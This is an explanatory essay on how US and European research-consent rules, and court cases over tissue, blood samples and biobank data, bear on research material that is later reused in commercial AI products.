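# When AI research becomes a commercial product: what consent and oversight should carry over

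## How the word "research" decides which rules apply

Commercial AI systems often contain material that began as research, such as a dataset a university collected, patient records a hospital released for a study, or a model volunteers tested. Research on people has its own rules, which governments wrote largely in response to abuses in medicine. These rules require consent and outside review for some work, and provisions known as research exemptions release other work from some or all of these duties. Commercialization comes later, when someone sells or licenses the data, the model or the test, or puts it into a product. Whether a duty from the research stage still applies after that depends first on how the law classified the work at the start.

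Suppose a university team serves volunteers one meal in front of a television and another without it, and records how much they eat. A colleague later removes the names from the records and uses them to train an algorithm that predicts how much a person will eat while watching. A company then licenses the algorithm for a diet app. The case is invented, but its two university stages follow scenarios that Iris Jenkins, a research integrity director at Virginia Tech, presented in September 2024 to a workshop of the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). In the workshop summary, OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), Jenkins treats the meal study as clearly research. The training project is harder to classify and may not count as involving human subjects, even though it uses data about the same people's meals.

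### Research and practice

A 1974 law created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to set out ethical principles for research on people and to find the boundary between research and ordinary medical practice. *The Belmont Report*, which the commission dated April 1979, defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

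Research differs from practice in what it is designed to do, not in how new it is. A surgeon who departs from standard practice is not doing research for that reason alone, even if people call the operation experimental. The commission did, however, want radically new procedures to be formally studied early. When an activity combines research and practice, the commission's general rule was that any element of research requires review.

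Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" and trace the sharp line between research and practice in bioethics back to the commission. The model suits hospitals, where doctors with duties to their patients do the work that isn't research, much better than it suits software companies. Engineers who train an AI model for sale are not treating anyone and may have no interest in generalizable knowledge, so their work can fall outside research without belonging to any profession with duties to the people in the data.

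The commission considered what happens after a study ends only under the heading of justice. It wrote that therapeutic devices and procedures developed through publicly funded research should not benefit only people who can afford them, and that researchers should not draw subjects unduly from groups unlikely to benefit from later applications. The regulations include a clause on the fair selection of subjects but none on who can afford the product.

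### The Common Rule as a path of questions

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it dates from 1991 and stayed almost unchanged until it was revised in 2017. Researchers had to comply with the revision from January 2019. The revised wording is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule relies on ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, to review research on people before it starts. It works as a series of questions, and the answers to several of them can take a project outside the rule. Assume for now that a federal agency paid for both the meal study and the training project.

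The definition of research keeps the commission's phrase about generalizable knowledge and adds that the investigation must be systematic. It expressly excludes journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations. Whether the results are published makes no difference. AI raises a doubt because a team can argue that it is only fitting a tool to data, not seeking knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, considered that argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) and found it sound only for an algorithm that will never leave its original dataset. The committee compared a tool for a broader community, or for data that nobody has collected yet, to a new diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight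 for it. On that reading, the eating algorithm is research, and so is nearly any model that someone would want to sell.

Under the rule, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator either obtains information or samples through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples. The volunteers at the meals qualify through interaction. Nobody in the training project meets the volunteers, so they can qualify only under the second part of the definition. Some developers might argue that their work is not "about" anyone, because a team that scrapes faces from websites to characterize faces in general has no interest in the particular people. SACHRP rejected this reading, saying that the drafters did not intend such an inquiry and that it would complicate every decision about exemptions.

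Many training sets fall outside the human-subjects rules because their information is not identifiable. Private information is identifiable when the investigator who holds it knows whose it is or "may readily" find out, regardless of what the original collector knows. A colleague who receives meal records without names, and cannot readily trace them, therefore has no human subjects, and the project needs neither committee review nor consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a genome sequence, once stripped of name and address, does not count as readily identifiable.

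De-identified data, from which someone has removed names and other listed identifiers, may still be traceable. At the OHRP workshop, Benjamin Silverman, a psychiatrist who chairs an IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, described four ways to de-identify data: deleting key fields, blurring them, replacing them with a code, or stripping them irreversibly. Each method protects less than it appears to once someone can link the records to other datasets, which AI makes easier. Silverman warned that de-identification may give "a false sense of security". The drafters of the revision anticipated some of this and required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year, and then at least every four years. In October 2022 SACHRP called that re-examination overdue.

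Is the research exempt? A project with identifiable people in its data can still leave the path through one of eight exemptions. The fourth matters most for AI. It covers secondary use, meaning use of data or samples for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, and it requires no consent. Any one of four grounds is enough:

- The information or samples are publicly available.
- The investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and will not re-identify them.
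- The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, already regulates the use of the health information as research, health care operations or public health work.
- A federal agency is using information that the government collected for other purposes, under federal privacy statutes.

Research can qualify for the exemption because its information is publicly available, no matter who made it public or why. A photograph that a friend posted qualifies as easily as one that the subject posted. There may also be no record of the decision, since HHS declined in 2017 to require researchers to document why a project is exempt. In the July 2022 version of its AI advice, SACHRP called the use of this exemption for social media posts and de-identified medical records "particularly problematic". The October version drops that phrase but explains the problem more fully. Patients cannot get care without creating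 a medical record, so they never had a chance to decline the research.

Exemptions 7 and 8 rest on broad consent, which is consent to unspecified future studies. Exemption 7 allows an institution to store identifiable data or samples for such studies, and exemption 8 allows researchers to use them. An IRB does only a limited review for each, mainly of whether the consent is valid and, for exemption 8, whether the new study falls within its scope. The consent form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also describe the kinds of institutions that may do them and the period of storage and use, which can be indefinite. Unless the institution will report each study to the donors, the form must warn them that they will not be told the details and might have refused some of the studies.

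Institutions have a reason not to ask people for broad consent. If a person refuses, no IRB may later waive consent for research use of that person's identifiable material, but an institution that never asked could still obtain a waiver. As the rule is worded, a refusal protects only identifiable material, so an institution could still remove the names after a refusal.

If a project gets this far, the IRB can waive consent when five conditions hold. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. It must be impracticable without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable material, without the identifiers. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and they should get further information afterwards where appropriate. SACHRP thought it "very likely" that AI research at this stage would qualify. Silverman likewise reports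 that developers working with hospitals train most medical AI models on existing records, typically under a waiver.

### What the committee may weigh and what people hear

Even full review barely addresses commercialization. An IRB weighs risks to subjects against benefits, including the importance of the knowledge, but the rule excludes the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from those risks. An IRB may therefore count society's expected gains from an AI system, but not harm to a group whom the finished system profiles. SACHRP objected to this imbalance. An IRB that follows the rule has little basis for asking how the diet app will use its predictions.

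When researchers collect identifiable information or samples, an ordinary consent form must state either that they may remove the identifiers and use or share the material for future studies without asking again, or that they will not use or share it for future studies, even without identifiers. Both statements refer to "future research studies", so read literally, neither covers use in a product.

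The 2017 revision added a notice that does mention money. Where appropriate, the consent form must state that the subject's biospecimens may be used for commercial profit, even without identifiers, and whether the subject will share in that profit. This requirement only informs donors and gives them no share and no veto beyond the choice to take part. It applies only to biospecimens, so the volunteers whose meals trained the algorithm would have had no right to the notice, and neither would people who gave photographs, voice recordings or conversations. When an IRB waives consent altogether, there is no consent form in which to include the notice.

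### Why de-identified samples stayed outside

In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies proposed a revision that went much further than the final rule. It would have counted every biospecimen as a human subject, with or without identifiers, so most research on stored tissue would have needed consent, usually broad consent. Their main argument was about legitimacy. They believed that most people wanted a say over the use of their tissue and that publicly funded science could not go on ignoring that wish.

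The responses were largely hostile. AAMC, the Association of American Medical Colleges, counted more than 2,100 comments in total. Heather Pierce, a member of its staff, argued that the proposed consent was too vague to mean anything and would create a new privacy risk by tying previously unidentified samples to signed forms. Other commenters preferred penalties for researchers who re-identify samples. SACHRP suggested public education, a right to opt out and strict legal consequences for re-identification. A California health department employee described a problem with the blood spots that hospitals take from newborns. Only 52 percent of parents got the chance to consent to research, and 90 percent of those agreed. The employee feared that most parents would never be asked because of a lack of staff.

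In the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the agencies explained that they dropped the proposal because comments had raised enough doubt that the public wanted it and enough concern that it would harm research. They also considered the existing protection sufficient, since a federally funded investigator who re-identifies a sample is then doing human subjects research without the approval the rule requires. The profit notice was part of what they offered instead, in response to commenters who wanted a share of the proceeds. *Regulating Research with Biospecimens under the Revised Common Rule* (2017), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, described "a collective sigh of relief" among researchers.

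The evidence against the premise was weaker than the retreat suggests. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research institutions, sorted the comments by respondent. Among patients who addressed the samples proposal, 97 percent opposed it. Among the general public, 55 percent opposed it and 45 percent supported it. People choose whether to comment on federal rules, so neither figure measures public opinion, and a split of 55 to 45 is too close to settle the matter. The practical objections were stronger. The defense based on re-identification also has a gap, because it depends on federal funding, which a company that buys de-identified samples may not have.

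The proposal concerned samples. Had it passed, de-identified text, images and records would still have been outside the rule.

### Work that the rule does not reach

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, which leaves out most privately funded company work. A company that studies its own users with its own money therefore usually doesn't have to get IRB review under this rule. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of medical products, some states add duties of their own, and a company can follow the Common Rule voluntarily. In 2015 federal agencies proposed extending the rule to certain clinical trials without federal funding, but they dropped the extension, saying that it needed further deliberation.

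The original federal grant does not bring every later use of a dataset under the rule. If the diet company pays for further training on the nameless meal records, that work is outside the rule both because it has no federal support and because it involves no identifiable person. Review is patchy even where researchers deal with people directly. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the OHRP workshop that IRBs review surprisingly few of the AI projects that involve participants.

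SACHRP judged in 2022 that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in it, because researchers were relying on exemptions not written for large-scale data analysis. The committee asked whether researchers could combine datasets to build "virtual subjects" that resemble real people closely enough to reveal private facts about them but fall outside regulation. It urged the health secretary to reconsider identifiability, redraw the line between public and private information, and find ways to protect groups. These recommendations were only advisory, and *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subject Research* (Siviglia, 2025), a law review article by a cancer center's lawyer, still described federal guidance on AI and sensitive data as "minimal".

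Requiring more consent may not solve the problem. Silverman pointed out that it may be impracticable for datasets of the size AI needs, and that people who enroll in studies are not a representative sample, so a model trained only on volunteers could work less well for everyone else. This is a serious objection to asking each person for permission, but a much weaker one to telling people what happened to their data or limiting what a later buyer may do, since neither changes who is in the dataset.

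The American text has not changed since. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2018 version as current and listed whether it should apply to secondary research that uses identifiable information to develop AI as an open issue for policymakers. It also noted that the FDA had never finalized a 2022 proposal to bring its own rules into line with it. In June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a large program to speed up clinical trials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found that the program consisted mostly of proposals, draft guidance, requests for information and voluntary pilots. The part closest to the Common Rule would require a single IRB for FDA-regulated studies at several sites, which would change who reviews a study but not the definition of research.

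### Purpose limitation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities if they process personal data, regardless of who funds the work. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, an organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without new consent or a specific law that allows it, it must decide whether the new purpose is compatible by weighing the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards.

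Research gets an allowance. Under the same article, further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible, provided that the organization applies safeguards such as using no more data than it needs and replacing names with codes where the research permits. The regulation's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company laboratory can qualify. European data protection authorities have read the term more narrowly, as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. (The EU's AI Act and its copyright law have research exemptions of their own, with other tests.)

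The allowance covers reusing data for research, but not reusing research data for other purposes. If the meal study had taken place in Europe, the university could probably have reused the volunteers' records to train the algorithm as research. To use the same records in a diet app, the company would need fresh consent or an argument that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 89 has a similar limit. When processing serves both research and another purpose, the article's exceptions from people's data rights cover only the research. So in Europe, unlike under the Common Rule, a duty from the research stage can carry over. But the duty applies only to personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether a trained model still contains any, and a company that licenses only the algorithm may avoid the duty.

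European law, unlike the Common Rule, changed in this period. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, commercial or not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar definition, under which research may also further a commercial interest, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically trace the people behind them. For a company that receives research records without the key, that ruling may matter more than any definition of research, because purpose limitation does not apply to data that are not personal in the company's hands.

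## Tissue and blood samples that became products

People have had to sue for anything beyond the Common Rule's profit notice, such as a share of the money or a say over samples they had already given. American courts have heard these suits over tissue and blood since the 1980s, and the rulings are the closest precedent for people whose records or photographs end up in a product.

### Henrietta Lacks's cells

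In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the cervical tumor of Henrietta Lacks, a Black tobacco farmer and mother of five, without her knowledge or consent. No federal regulation then required them to ask for it. Lacks died later that year, at 31. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory. The Judge Alexander Williams Jr. Center at the University of Maryland says they contributed to polio, HPV and COVID-19 vaccines. The Hopkins laboratory gave the cells away to other scientists, but companies later sold them and used them to develop products.

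Henrietta Lacks's family learned of the HeLa cells only in the 1970s. They first got a formal say in 2013, after a German laboratory published the HeLa genome, which let anyone infer information about her living relatives. In an agreement that involved no money, the National Institutes of Health limited access to the sequence to researchers who apply for it and gave relatives seats on the panel that reviews the applications.

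In 2021 the estate of Henrietta Lacks sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company that sold HeLa cells, which came from her tumor. The estate claimed unjust enrichment, a doctrine under which a court can make a defendant give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Thermo Fisher replied that the estate had waited decades too long. They settled in August 2023 (WBUR, 2023) on terms that Cancer Health describes as confidential. The estate also sued three drug companies, Ultragenyx, Novartis and Viatris. In May 2024 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the Ultragenyx case. The estate sought all of Novartis's net profits from commercializing the cell line, according to CBS News. Novartis settled in early 2026 (PBS, *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells*, 2026), and the parties did not publish the terms. The suits against Ultragenyx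 and Viatris were still pending when Fierce Pharma published *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman*.

So no court has decided whether any of these companies owed the estate anything. The settlements are weak evidence about the law, because a company sued over the most famous example of tissue taken without consent has reasons to settle regardless of its chances in court.

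### Moore v. Regents of the University of California

John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukemia. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen to slow the disease, and Moore signed a consent form for the operation. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged for part of the spleen to go to a research unit and had not told him. For nearly seven years afterwards, Moore traveled from Seattle for follow-up visits that he believed his health required, and at these visits Golde took samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm.

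Golde turned Moore's white blood cells into a cell line. According to Quimbee's *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, the university held the patent, which listed Golde and a UCLA researcher, Shirley Quan, as inventors, and Golde licensed the line for commercial development. The biotechnology company Genetics Institute gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The drug company Sandoz added $110,000.

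Moore sued for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own, and for Golde's failure to tell him about the research and the money. The case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), reached the Supreme Court of California before any trial, so the justices assumed the facts in the complaint were true and decided only which claims the law allowed.

Justice Edward Panelli, writing for the majority, began with existing law. A plaintiff in conversion must have owned the thing or had a right to possess it. Moore never expected to get his spleen back, so he had to show that he still owned the cells after the surgery. Panelli gave three reasons to doubt it:

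- No earlier decision had recognized such ownership.
- A California statute required anyone who used human tissue for science to dispose of it afterwards by burial, burning or another safe method, which left the patient with very few of the rights that normally make up property.
- The patented cell line was factually and legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. A patent rewards inventive effort, and growing human cells in long-term culture took a good deal of it.

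The majority treated the remaining question, whether to extend conversion to cover Moore, as a matter of policy. Conversion is a strict liability claim, so people who use converted goods are liable even if they did not know anything was wrong. Laboratories routinely share cells, and a scientist who received a sample years later could owe damages to a patient they had never heard of. The majority warned that every sample would become "a ticket in a litigation lottery". Panelli thought that the legislature was better placed to make such a change, and that patients did not need it because the law of consent already protected them. The court also declined to force privacy and dignity into the "square hole of 'property'", a passage that *Newborn Screening Programs*, a 2026 post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, quotes with some irony.

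The disclosure claim rested on ordinary medical law. Patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, their consent is valid only if it is informed, and the doctor must tell them whatever is material to the decision. A doctor who is planning a research project or a contract may be tempted to order a procedure that does the patient little good. A reasonable patient would want to know about that temptation, even if the doctor resisted it. The court therefore required doctors to disclose personal interests unrelated to the patient's health, "whether research or economic", that may affect their medical judgment. A doctor who fails to disclose them may be liable for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to put the patient's interests first) or for treating the patient without informed consent.

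This duty bound Golde because he was treating Moore. Quan and the two companies also stood to gain from the cell line, but they were not treating Moore, so they owed him no disclosure of their own. The university could be liable only through its employees.

#### The dissents and later criticism

Justice Stanley Mosk dissented. He argued that property is a bundle of rights, and that the law can remove several without destroying the rest. Even if Moore could not take his spleen home, he at least had the same right as the defendants to contract with companies to exploit it. Mosk also thought the disclosure claim was a poor substitute, for three reasons. First, a patient must prove that he, and any reasonable person, would have refused the treatment if told, which is nearly impossible when the treatment is medically sound. Second, the claim lets a patient refuse commercial use but not set conditions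 for agreeing to it. Third, it does not apply to anyone outside the doctor-patient relationship.

Justice Allen Broussard agreed with the majority about disclosure but objected to its view of property on another ground. He argued that if a rival company had stolen the cells from UCLA's laboratory, UCLA could undoubtedly have sued for conversion, so the majority was treating the cells as property for everyone except Moore. Justice Armand Arabian had joined the majority partly because he found selling the body morally distasteful. Broussard answered that the ruling still let others sell Moore's cells and only kept Moore from the proceeds.

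In *Shamans, Software, and Spleens* (1996), the legal scholar James Boyle noted that the majority feared property rights for patients would obstruct research, yet accepted that property rights for inventors encourage it. He attributed this inconsistency to a habit of seeing the scientist as an author and the patient as raw material. An exclusive license, such as Golde's license to Genetics Institute, can obstruct the exchange of cells just as a patient's claim can.

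The majority's best argument, about the innocent scientist, would be a good reason to limit conversion to people who knew, or should have known, that the patient had not agreed, but it is hardly a reason to excuse Golde. The spleen operation supports Mosk's first point, since Moore would presumably have wanted it anyway. The follow-up visits are different, because Moore might well have stayed in Seattle if he had known their real purpose. He later took a settlement that he described as token.

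### Samples that people gave for research

Moore thought he was only getting treatment. Courts have usually left people who knowingly give samples to researchers in a weaker position than his, even though these donors can attach conditions.

Canavan disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder most common among Ashkenazi Jews. In 1987 Daniel Greenberg, whose children had the disease, persuaded the physician-researcher Reuben Matalon to look for the gene that causes it. Families and charities supplied blood, tissue, money and a confidential register of affected families. They later said they had expected a cheap and widely available test. Matalon's team found the gene in 1993. Miami Children's Hospital, which employed Matalon by then, patented it in 1997 without telling the families and began charging laboratories a royalty on each test.

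In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003), Florida federal judge Federico Moreno refused to extend Moore's duty of disclosure to researchers who are not treating the donor. He feared that donors who could demand financial details would end up controlling which research went ahead. The conversion claim also failed, since the families had given their samples voluntarily and kept no property in them. Moreno let the unjust enrichment claim continue. The families had put years of work and money into the search for the gene, which made them look more like collaborators than donors. In a later settlement, the hospital kept its royalties on clinical tests and let scientists looking for a cure use the gene without charge.

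*Washington University v. Catalona* (2007) was a dispute over who controlled research samples. William Catalona, a surgeon, had built up a large collection of prostate tissue and blood at the university. When he left for Northwestern in 2003, he asked the research participants to have their samples sent there, and about 6,000 signed a form requesting the transfer. The university sued to establish that it owned the collection, and a federal appeals court agreed. The court found that the participants had made gifts under Missouri law, because the consent forms referred to donation and carried the university's name. The forms also allowed participants to withdraw, but the judges read this as a right to stop taking part, not a right to send existing samples elsewhere.

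The participants' request was modest. They asked for no money and wanted their tissue used as they had agreed, for prostate cancer research under the doctor they trusted. The ruling also undercuts the idea that excised tissue cannot be property, because the university won by proving that it owned the tissue.

### A narrower promise: the Havasupai samples

Between 1990 and 1994, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from about 200 members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a very high rate of diabetes. Members understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The researchers gained publications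 and degrees from this work, and no company was involved. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out about these other uses in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation.

The tribe and some of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2008 on procedural grounds. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the blood. No judge decided whether the form's broad wording covered the later studies. The settlement shows that an institution may be unwilling to defend a signed form in court when staff described something much narrower to the people signing it. Donors also got their samples back, which the court in *Catalona* had refused to allow.

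### Blood that states take from newborns

The Canavan families donated their tissue, but hospitals collect newborn blood spots by pricking the baby's heel, usually because state law requires it. A state laboratory then tests the blood for dozens of rare disorders. Over 98 percent of US newborns are tested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case* (2026). Several states have kept the cards with the leftover blood for years and let researchers use them. Parents have mostly accepted the test but sued over the leftover blood.

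Texas had been storing the cards since 2002 without telling parents. Five parents sued in 2009, in *Beleno v. Lakey*, and the state settled by agreeing to destroy about 5.3 million samples. According to *The Independent*, some scientists objected at the time that destroying them would harm future research. In 2010 *The Texas Tribune* reported that the state had also given hundreds of samples to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database.

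A 2006 Minnesota law required written informed consent before a government agency could store or use genetic information, unless another law expressly allowed it. In *Bearder v. State of Minnesota* (2011), parents won a ruling from the state's supreme court that a blood sample counts as genetic information because it contains DNA. The state's newborn screening law expressly allowed the health department to test the blood and follow up on the results, but any other storage or use required consent. The ruling did not depend on the parents owning the blood. The state destroyed 1.1 million samples under a 2014 settlement, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), a law firm that represents parents in a similar case. Later in 2014, the legislature made long-term storage the default again, unless parents object.

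#### Michigan

Michigan threw away its newborn blood-spot cards until the 1980s. It now keeps them for up to a century in a Detroit warehouse and supplies spots to researchers through its BioTrust for Health program. Since 2010 the state has asked parents for permission to use the spots in research. Four families sued in 2018 and won an early appeal that allowed the case to go ahead (JURIST, *Federal appeals court allows parents' claims against Michigan*, 2019).

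After a trial, Judge Thomas Ludington ruled for the families in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the consent form did not disclose that researchers pay for the spots or that police can sometimes get them. Some of the paying researchers worked for profit, according to News From The States' *Parents score victory in federal civil rights battle over baby blood spots*. Review inside the program appears to have been nominal. Notice & Comment, citing Ludington's opinion, reports that BioTrust had approved every disposition of blood spots over 11 years and had no known record of how many samples had gone to researchers.

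The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reversed the ruling in June 2025. Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit rules Michigan's baby blood screening program does not violate parents'* (2025) quotes Judge Richard Griffin's opinion for a unanimous panel. Parents have a constitutional right to direct their children's medical care, but Griffin found nothing medical in "the literal act of storing" a card, or in research on it. The court also rejected the families' claims under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. It reasoned that storing a card is not a search because it reveals nothing, and that giving the card to a private researcher is not a search because the government learns nothing from what the researcher finds. A seizure requires a possessory interest, which is determined by state law, and the families had cited no Michigan law that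 gave them one in the cards.

In January 2026 the families' lawyer asked the US Supreme Court to review the case (Ellison, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Ellison argued that the appeals court had no live dispute over the families' cards to decide, because the state had already returned them, and that the appeals court had put property concepts in place of privacy. The Supreme Court declined the case on March 23, 2026, which leaves the ruling binding in the Sixth Circuit's four states but implies no view of its merits.

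#### New Jersey

New Jersey was keeping its blood sample cards for 23 years when Hannah Lovaglio and two other parents sued in November 2023. According to the Institute for Justice, which represents the three, the handout parents received about the test didn't mention how long the state would keep the blood or what it could do with it. In 2022, it had become public that state officials had given samples to police without a warrant.

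The state changed its policy during the suit. Since June 2024 it has kept cards for two years after a negative result and ten after a positive one. It tells parents on a new card that it uses the blood only for screening, quality control and developing new tests, and that it will not release identified samples to outsiders, except police, without consent. The attorney general also ordered police to use a warrant or certain kinds of subpoena to obtain samples, but private citizens cannot enforce that order.

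In August 2025, Judge Georgette Castner followed the Sixth Circuit and dismissed the parents' constitutional claims because they had not shown a possessory interest. She allowed them to amend the claims, then dismissed the amended version on October 30, 2026. According to The Dispute Index's *New Jersey defends blood-sample retention; parents demand consent* (2026), she also found that the parents lacked standing to challenge possible uses or sharing of the blood, because a state official had sworn that the laboratory used their children's samples only for the first screening. The parents say they will appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Court Dismisses New Jersey Parents' Lawsuit Challenging Retention of Baby Blood* (2026).

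#### Privacy without property

Notice & Comment objects to both rulings, arguing that a reasonable expectation of privacy should be enough to challenge a seizure, as it already is for a search. The post compares them with *Moore*, in which the California justices told Moore that he did not need property rights because other law would protect his privacy and dignity. Thirty-five years later, federal judges told parents that the Fourth Amendment could not protect their children's privacy here because they had no property rights. The two positions are awkward to reconcile but not strictly contradictory, since *Moore* was a state case about private damages and does not bind a federal court on the Constitution. A family could still be denied property rights under the first and Fourth Amendment protection under the second.

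Legislatures can close the gap. Since 2004, Alaska law has declared a DNA sample to be the exclusive property of the person it came from, though the law's restrictions do not apply to newborn screening. In Congress, Senator Rand Paul has blocked renewal of the federal newborn screening program, partly over consent, and *Newborn screening faces a privacy crossroads* (Clinical Laboratory News, 2026) attributes the continuing lack of a long-term renewal to disputes over stored blood. Officials who skipped consent to protect a useful research collection have put some of the support for screening itself at risk.

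### What plaintiffs have been able to win

Courts have been most willing to help when someone broke a specific promise or duty at the time of collection. Golde had a duty to tell Moore the truth before operating, and Minnesota had a statute that limited what officials could do with a sample. These protections depend on a relationship or a statute that may not cover a later buyer of the material. A software company that trains a model on hospital records is in Sandoz's position rather than Golde's. It can also use Panelli's point about the cell line to argue that a trained model is different from the records used to train it.

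None of these plaintiffs won a share of the profits by judgment. Unjust enrichment has come closest, since it survived a motion to dismiss in *Greenberg* and in the Lacks estate's suit against Ultragenyx. It does not require the plaintiff to own the product. But the Canavan families could point to money and years of organizing, and the Lacks estate to a single woman whose cells are the whole product. Someone who contributed one scan among a million has a much smaller claim, and would probably do better as part of a group that bargains before handing anything over. (Benefit sharing of that kind is now a policy proposal in its own right.)

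People have found it easier to get samples destroyed or returned, mostly through settlements, than to get money. These remedies work well for physical samples but less well for data. Michigan gave the families back their children's blood spots but kept the test results and other data in a computer system, and its officials told the trial court that deleting them was not "doable".

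## Biobanks that ask for commercial use in advance

Some of the suits over tissue and blood might never have arisen if someone had told donors at the start that companies were involved. UK Biobank, a British research charity, and 23andMe, an American seller of DNA tests, both told people that businesses might use their data and that they would get no share of the proceeds.

### What UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to

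UK Biobank, a charity, recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. Each volunteer answered questions about health and lifestyle, gave samples and let UK Biobank follow their medical records. According to UK Biobank's (2026) report on its recent data breach, they agreed that academic and industrial researchers anywhere could use their data on equal terms for health-related research in the public interest. On the consent form they also gave up all rights to their samples and accepted that they would not benefit financially if the research led to a commercial treatment.

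This is much more than John Moore's doctor told him, but the consent is still broad. Nobody in 2006 could have listed the studies, and the main limits on them are the words "health-related" and "public interest".

A company applies for access to UK Biobank in much the same way as a university. It must have a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. UK Biobank's epidemiologists examine the proposed project, and Ethox, an ethics center at Oxford, reviews applications. An Access Committee can refer applications to ethics advisers or a panel of participants. The company then signs a standard contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, which limits it to the approved project and forbids it to sell or pass on the data. It does not need separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's approval covers every project.

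Companies have paid UK Biobank the same access fees as universities. In the early 2020s, these ran from £3,000 to £9,000 for three years, depending on the data. Four drug companies also put £100 million into sequencing the volunteers' genomes and got nine months of exclusive access to the results. Every user must publish its findings and return its results for others to use, but UK Biobank does not claim a share of users' inventions.

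The sharpest dispute over commercial access was about insurers. In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with firms in the insurance business, including Lydia.ai, a Toronto company that uses AI to predict people's health. During recruitment, UK Biobank had assured the public that insurers would not get volunteers' information. It replied that this assurance was about identifiable individuals and that the consent covered health research by companies. Volunteers are unlikely to have understood it that way, although the reading is possible. The Havasupai case was also about a broad consent form that participants had understood more narrowly. According to the Yale School of Public Health's data guide *UK Biobank*, the biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies.

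### Models trained on the volunteers' data

Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a company that trains an AI model on individual volunteers' records owns the model's design and its parameters, the numbers the model learns from the data. The company must return the parameters to UK Biobank, which can share them with other approved researchers. It may supply the trained model to outsiders on its own terms, unless the model could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Researchers may not feed the records into a publicly available generative model.

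The company itself must judge whether its model could reproduce the records. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, a committee of its board, has since warned of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce them, and called for a faster review of the risk. UK LLC (2026), another British data service, does not let researchers take any AI model out of its secure system.

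The guidance does not require outside customers to use a finished model for health research, so an insurer that cannot apply for the data might still license a model trained on it. The original contract may prevent some such deals, but the data's limit to health-related research does not clearly apply to the model.

Volunteers' data can also help a commercial model without being used to train it. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026) describes AlphaGenome Atlas, a Google DeepMind dataset that predicts the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. A researcher at Exeter tested it on the genomes of more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants and found 22 percent more associations in the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins. The Atlas is free for academic use, and DeepMind plans to offer commercial access through Google Cloud.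 The test gave the product credibility, but the rules on trained models do not cover this use of volunteers' data.

### The listings of April 2026

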